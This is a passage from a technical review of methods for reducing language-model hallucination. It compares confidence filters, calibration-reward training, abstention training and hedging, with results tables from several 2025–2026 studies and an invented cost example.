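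Training a model to abstain can have the same problem, because the model also has to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. *KARL* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning with rewards for abstaining tends to suppress right answers along with wrong ones.

### Training a model to state its confidence

Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR) trains a model to give an answer and then a confidence figure. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use this reward:

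reward = C − (q − C)²

C is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. With a confidence of 0.8, a right answer gets a reward of 0.96 and a wrong one gets −0.64. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when q equals p, where it is p². The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by choosing the answer with the highest p and stating p as its confidence.

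Not every penalty for bad estimates has this property. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn −0.19 on average, even if the model stated its confidence accurately. A wrong answer given with zero confidence would earn 0, so the model could gain by answering wrongly on purpose.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA questions. Each question came with eight paragraphs, which included both, one or neither of the two relevant ones. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across ten groups of answers, sorted by confidence.

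| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other tests | Calibration error, six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR made the model's confidence figures far more accurate, with almost no drop in correct answers. On unfamiliar tests, however, the figures were still off by 21 points on average, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers.

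Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, first put a confidence threshold in the prompt and penalized wrong answers more when the threshold was higher. The model's refusal rate hardly changed with the threshold and was too high even when the prompt allowed any guess. They then had the model state its confidence and averaged the reward over all possible thresholds, which gives the same reward formula as RLCR. They also tested a version that takes confidence from the critic, a network that predicts rewards during some kinds of reinforcement learning, and found it a strong baseline.

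Wu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics. Its calibration error on SimpleQA's factual questions was about the same as that of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its accuracy was much lower. The model had become better at judging its answers without learning the facts it lacked.

An application still needs a rule for turning confidence into a decision. He and colleagues cite this as a reason to train the model to decide for itself whether to answer, given a target accuracy in the prompt.

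### Confident errors about known facts

A confidence filter can't catch an error that the model makes confidently. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, measured how often this happens with facts the model knows. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B on two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions:

1. They asked each question six times and sorted the facts into known and missing by the same rule as in Simhi's 2024 study (all six answers right, or none).
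2. They asked the questions about known facts again with different prompts. Some were ordinary requests for help, some told the model to be accurate and some gave it a persona. Another described a weak student who only had to pass a test.
3. They measured the model's certainty in each wrong answer by the probability of its first token, by the gap between the two likeliest first tokens and by semantic entropy.
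4. For each measure, they found the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones, and counted wrong answers above it as certain.

The models knew about 66% of the TriviaQA answers and 31% of the Natural Questions answers. With the new prompts, they gave wrong answers to 4–6% of the known questions in TriviaQA and 7–14% in Natural Questions. For example, Llama correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal but changed its answer to the Arctic fox when told to be truthful and accurate.

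Models were certain when they made between 9% and 43% of these errors, depending on the model, the questions and the measure of certainty. Filters miss these certain errors because all three measures depend on how strongly the current prompt favours an answer. If the prompt strongly favours "Arctic fox", that answer has a high probability and repeated samples agree on it, even though another prompt would produce the right answer. A stricter threshold would catch more of these errors but also reject more right answers, many of which were given with low certainty.

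Rewording the prompt exposes some of these errors, but confident errors tend to recur. On Natural Questions, the confident errors under two different prompts overlapped by 13–41% on average, compared with 4–14% for random selections of the models' errors. Filters based on certainty performed much worse on confident errors than on errors in general. Probes did better, and training them on extra examples of confident errors improved their results by another 1–5%.

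Even so, these errors were a small part of the total. Given ordinary requests for help, Llama got about 3 of every 100 TriviaQA questions wrong despite knowing the answer. Even if it was certain in 43% of those cases, that would be only one or two questions. It didn't know the answer to about 31 of every 100. HACK didn't measure how often models are certain when they lack a fact, so it doesn't show what share of all errors a filter would miss.

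Better elicitation can't supply missing facts. Simhi and colleagues shifted models' activations in a direction associated with correct answers, which corrected 13–21% of errors on known facts but only 5–7% of errors on missing facts. For missing facts, an uncertainty estimate can help determine when the model should abstain. In larger models, such as those Calderon and colleagues tested, failed recall seems to cause a greater share of errors, so better elicitation could prevent more of them.

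### Direct comparisons

Four studies from 2026 offer some direct evidence, but each either combines the two approaches or leaves one at a disadvantage.

**VeriFY.** *Do I Really Know?* (Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues, 2026) trained models to check their own answers. In the training examples, a model answers a question, answers a related question without seeing its first reply, and then answers the original question again. A larger model writes the related question and judges whether the two answers to the original agree. The final reply is the answer if they agree and an abstention if they don't. Training skips the parts of each example that contain wrong answers, so the model doesn't learn false facts.

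VeriFY was compared with a filter that samples several answers and abstains when they disagree. The table shows results on TriviaQA for the version of VeriFY that skips only the wrong parts.

| Model | Original | Sampling filter | VeriFY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 77.0% right, 22.0% wrong | 74.0% right, 11.3% wrong | 74.3% right, 9.7% wrong |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.8% right, 23.1% wrong | 72.8% right, 13.7% wrong | 72.0% right, 8.8% wrong |
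| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.9% right, 14.8% wrong | 58.4% right, 2.1% wrong | 75.0% right, 10.1% wrong |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 55.5% right, 40.5% wrong | 14.8% right, 1.7% wrong | 50.0% right, 13.7% wrong |

VeriFY had a small lead on Gemma 2 9B and a much larger one on Qwen2.5 3B. But the filter relied on each model to judge whether its own samples agreed, and the smaller Qwen and Llama models often got this wrong. For VeriFY's training data, the researchers used a 27-billion-parameter judge and removed misleading examples by using the correct answers. A filter with a better judge might have discarded far fewer right answers.

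The ranking also depends on the penalty for wrong answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, the original model and VeriFY both have a net score of 65, and the filter has 56. If each wrong answer loses three points, the filter scores highest at 52, followed by VeriFY at 45 and the original at 36.

VeriFY is also close to an uncertainty method, because the trained model writes a verdict on its answer before deciding whether to give it. The experiment mainly shows that a model can learn to do some of the filtering itself. The training examples don't transfer well between model families. Qwen2.5 7B hardly ever abstained after training on examples from Gemma 2 9B.

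**An instruction against a gate.** Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, compared a prompt that told the model to abstain when evidence was insufficient with a gate that blocks poorly supported answers. The gate calculates:

support deficit = 1 − (A + P + C) / 3

A is the agreement among three answers, P is how little the answer changes when the question is reworded, and C is the share of the answer's main words that appear in the supplied text. The gate blocks any answer with a deficit above 0.55. The table shows how often each model answered when it should have abstained or, in a few cases, gave a wrong answer.

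| Method | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Instruction | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| Gate | 20% | 18% | 24% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 4% |

The instruction alone removed nearly all the errors, but it made GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini refuse 10% of the answerable questions. The gate refused no answerable questions, but on both models it let through 70% of the answers to questions with conflicting sources. The models had picked one source and repeated its answer consistently. For example, an answer with an agreement of 0.67, a similarity of 0.46 and a word overlap of 0.26 has a deficit of 0.54, just under the limit.

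This test is too small to support strong conclusions. Only ten of its 50 questions were answerable, so the 10% refusal rate reflects a single refused question. A model that refused every question would have scored 80%, the same as GPT-4o mini with the gate. All three models are old, and the questions tested their use of supplied text rather than recall from memory.

In *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)*, Franzmeyer, Sravankumar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on the correct parts of their own answers. For biographies, a program deleted the false claims. For mathematics and code, where each step depends on earlier ones, it cut the answer at the first error and added "Unsure from here". A developer can make the finished model more cautious by building the training data from the model's weaker attempts.

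The most cautious version of Llama 3 70B raised the share of correct statements from 51% to 87% across biographies, mathematics, medicine and code, but it gave only 25% of the statements needed for complete answers. The abstract's figure of 53% is relative to standard fine-tuning, so it is consistent with the 25% if standard fine-tuning gave about 47% of the needed statements.

Franzmeyer and colleagues compared HALT with other kinds of training, but not with a confidence filter. On biographies, they combined correctness and completeness into a score from 0 to 1. HALT scored higher than FactTune with Llama 3 8B (0.28 to 0.24) but lower with Mistral 7B (0.13 to 0.20). When they defined a complete answer as whatever the original model could get right, HALT led by a wide margin. That definition favors HALT, because its training data contains only statements the original model could get right.

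*FAITH* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the last of the four, feeds an uncertainty estimate back into the model. It samples six answers to each training question and labels the question by whether any answer was right and whether the answers had a semantic entropy of zero. It then trains the model to answer with this label in its prompt. For a new question, a second model predicts the label, and a third can correct the answer using Wikipedia passages.

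With Llama 3 8B, FAITH correctly answered 74.3% of the questions it counted as known, compared with 64.3% for DPO on factual preferences. It still scored 73.8% without the Wikipedia passages, so retrieval explains little of the lead. With supervised fine-tuning alone, labels in words also worked slightly better than numerical estimates (72.3% against 70.2%).

The comparison with DPO is uneven because FAITH runs two or three models per question and DPO runs one. The cause of FAITH's gain is also unclear. Its reward includes a bonus or penalty of up to two points, depending on the question's label. This amount is the same for every answer to a question, so it can't by itself train the model to favor one answer over another.

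### How the cost of an error changes the choice

An invented example shows why neither approach is always better. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. A confidence filter leaves 52 right and 15 wrong answers and withholds the other 33. Accuracy training produces 66 right and 34 wrong answers. Each right answer is worth one point, and each withheld answer is worth zero.

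| Method | Right | Wrong | Score if an error costs 0.25 | Score if an error costs 1 | Score if an error costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60 | 40 | 50 | 20 | −60 |
| Confidence filter | 52 | 15 | 48.25 | 37 | 7 |
| Accuracy training | 66 | 34 | 57.5 | 32 | −36 |

The filter is better than the training only when the penalty for an error is more than about 0.74 points. If the penalty is below 0.32 points, the filter is worse than doing nothing, because withholding right answers loses more points than preventing errors saves. A penalty that low might suit someone looking for ideas to check, but it would not suit someone looking up a drug dose.

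### Hedging instead of abstaining

The filter withheld 33 answers, 8 of which were right. An application could instead show all 33 with a warning. Yona and colleagues favour this approach and propose a standard for it called "faithful uncertainty". The wording of an answer should match how consistently the model would give it. The model should say it is unsure if it would often give a conflicting answer when asked again, and sound confident if it would nearly always repeat the answer, even when the answer is wrong.

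They argue that this is more achievable than eliminating errors, because the model only has to report its own state, whether or not that state matches the world. Users would get doubtful answers as suggestions to check, much as a doctor distinguishes a hunch from a diagnosis. The model could also use its uncertainty to determine when to search the web and how much to rely on the results.

Current models are far from this standard and often sound certain about answers that change between samples. Training them to meet it is difficult because a fixed set of examples goes out of date as the model learns. A model may also learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question contains a rare name. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) tries to avoid fixed examples by rewarding the model for monitoring its own performance.

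The case against hedging is that people ask questions to get right answers, and a hedge leaves them to do the checking. Someone who can't check gains little from "possibly 1987". Yona and colleagues acknowledge that users may prefer decisive answers and see constant hedging as incompetence. They reply that a hedge can be limited to one date or one line of code, and that developers should also keep adding knowledge to models. They also propose calling only confident errors hallucinations. Under that definition, a model could lower its hallucination rate without answering any more questions correctly, so a fair test would still count hedged errors.

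Whether warnings are better than abstentions depends on how users respond to the warnings. In the invented example, showing the 33 doubtful answers adds 8 right ones and 25 wrong ones. If a right answer with a warning is worth a full point, showing them helps only when a wrong answer with a warning loses less than 0.32 points. That is plausible for users who check the answers, but not for users who ignore warnings.

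A third position is that if models encode whether a statement is true, a good enough probe could let a filter remove wrong answers while keeping nearly all the right ones. Yona and colleagues doubt that models have such a signal of truth for every obscure fact, because probes often fail on new kinds of question. HACK gives some support to both sides, since its probes worked across different prompts but missed some of the confident errors.

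### Combining the approaches

The simplest way to combine the two methods is to train a model for accuracy and then filter its answers. If the filter in the invented example kept the same proportions of right and wrong answers after training, it would leave about 57 right and 13 wrong. If each error subtracts one point, the score would be 44, which is better than either method alone. If each error subtracts 0.25, the score would be about 54, which is worse than the trained model's score without the filter. These estimates are too high if training mostly corrects errors the filter would have caught anyway.

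Uncertainty estimates can also help during training, as in FactTune-MC, which uses them to rank answers. They can help choose between answers too. Damani and colleagues found that weighting votes by an RLCR model's stated confidence gave better accuracy than plain majority voting, averaged over seven tests. Althoubi found no such benefit in 280 comparisons. The results may differ because Damani's model had learned to state its confidence accurately, but Damani and colleagues tested the method on only one model, which had 7 billion parameters.

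Methods can also estimate uncertainty for parts of an answer. Franzmeyer and colleagues trained a version of HALT that marks doubtful steps as uncertain instead of deleting them. Users can ignore the marked steps and get roughly the accuracy of ordinary HALT, or read everything and get about as much information as a model with standard fine-tuning would give.

### Whether accuracy training harms calibration

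Rewarding only right answers can make a model's stated confidence meaningless. In Damani's experiment, the model trained this way had a calibration error equal to its error rate (0.37 on HotpotQA and 0.46 on the other tests), as one would expect if it claimed almost complete confidence in every answer. Its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance (AUROC 0.50).

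On HotpotQA, the calibration error still fell from 0.53 to 0.37, but only because accuracy rose closer to the model's excessive confidence. On the other tests, accuracy hardly changed and the calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46. Later stages of training may also worsen calibration. In HACK, about a fifth of Mistral 7B's errors on known facts had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about a fifth of such errors by the version trained to follow instructions had a probability of at least 0.9.

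The training doesn't necessarily destroy the information that a filter needs. When Damani and colleagues used the probabilities of the model's answer tokens instead of its stated confidence, the AUROC on HotpotQA was 0.72, slightly better than RLCR's 0.69, but on the other tests it was only 0.60, compared with RLCR's 0.68. A developer who trains with a plain reward may therefore do better with token probabilities than with stated confidence, at least on questions like those in the training data.

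These results may not apply to every kind of accuracy training. RLCR, for example, kept nearly all the gain in accuracy while greatly improving calibration. Consistency training poses a particular risk to semantic entropy because it removes the disagreement between samples that the measure relies on. After any such training, developers should retest the confidence estimates on new questions with known answers and reset the filter's threshold, because a score that used to mean an 80% chance of being right may now mean a different chance.
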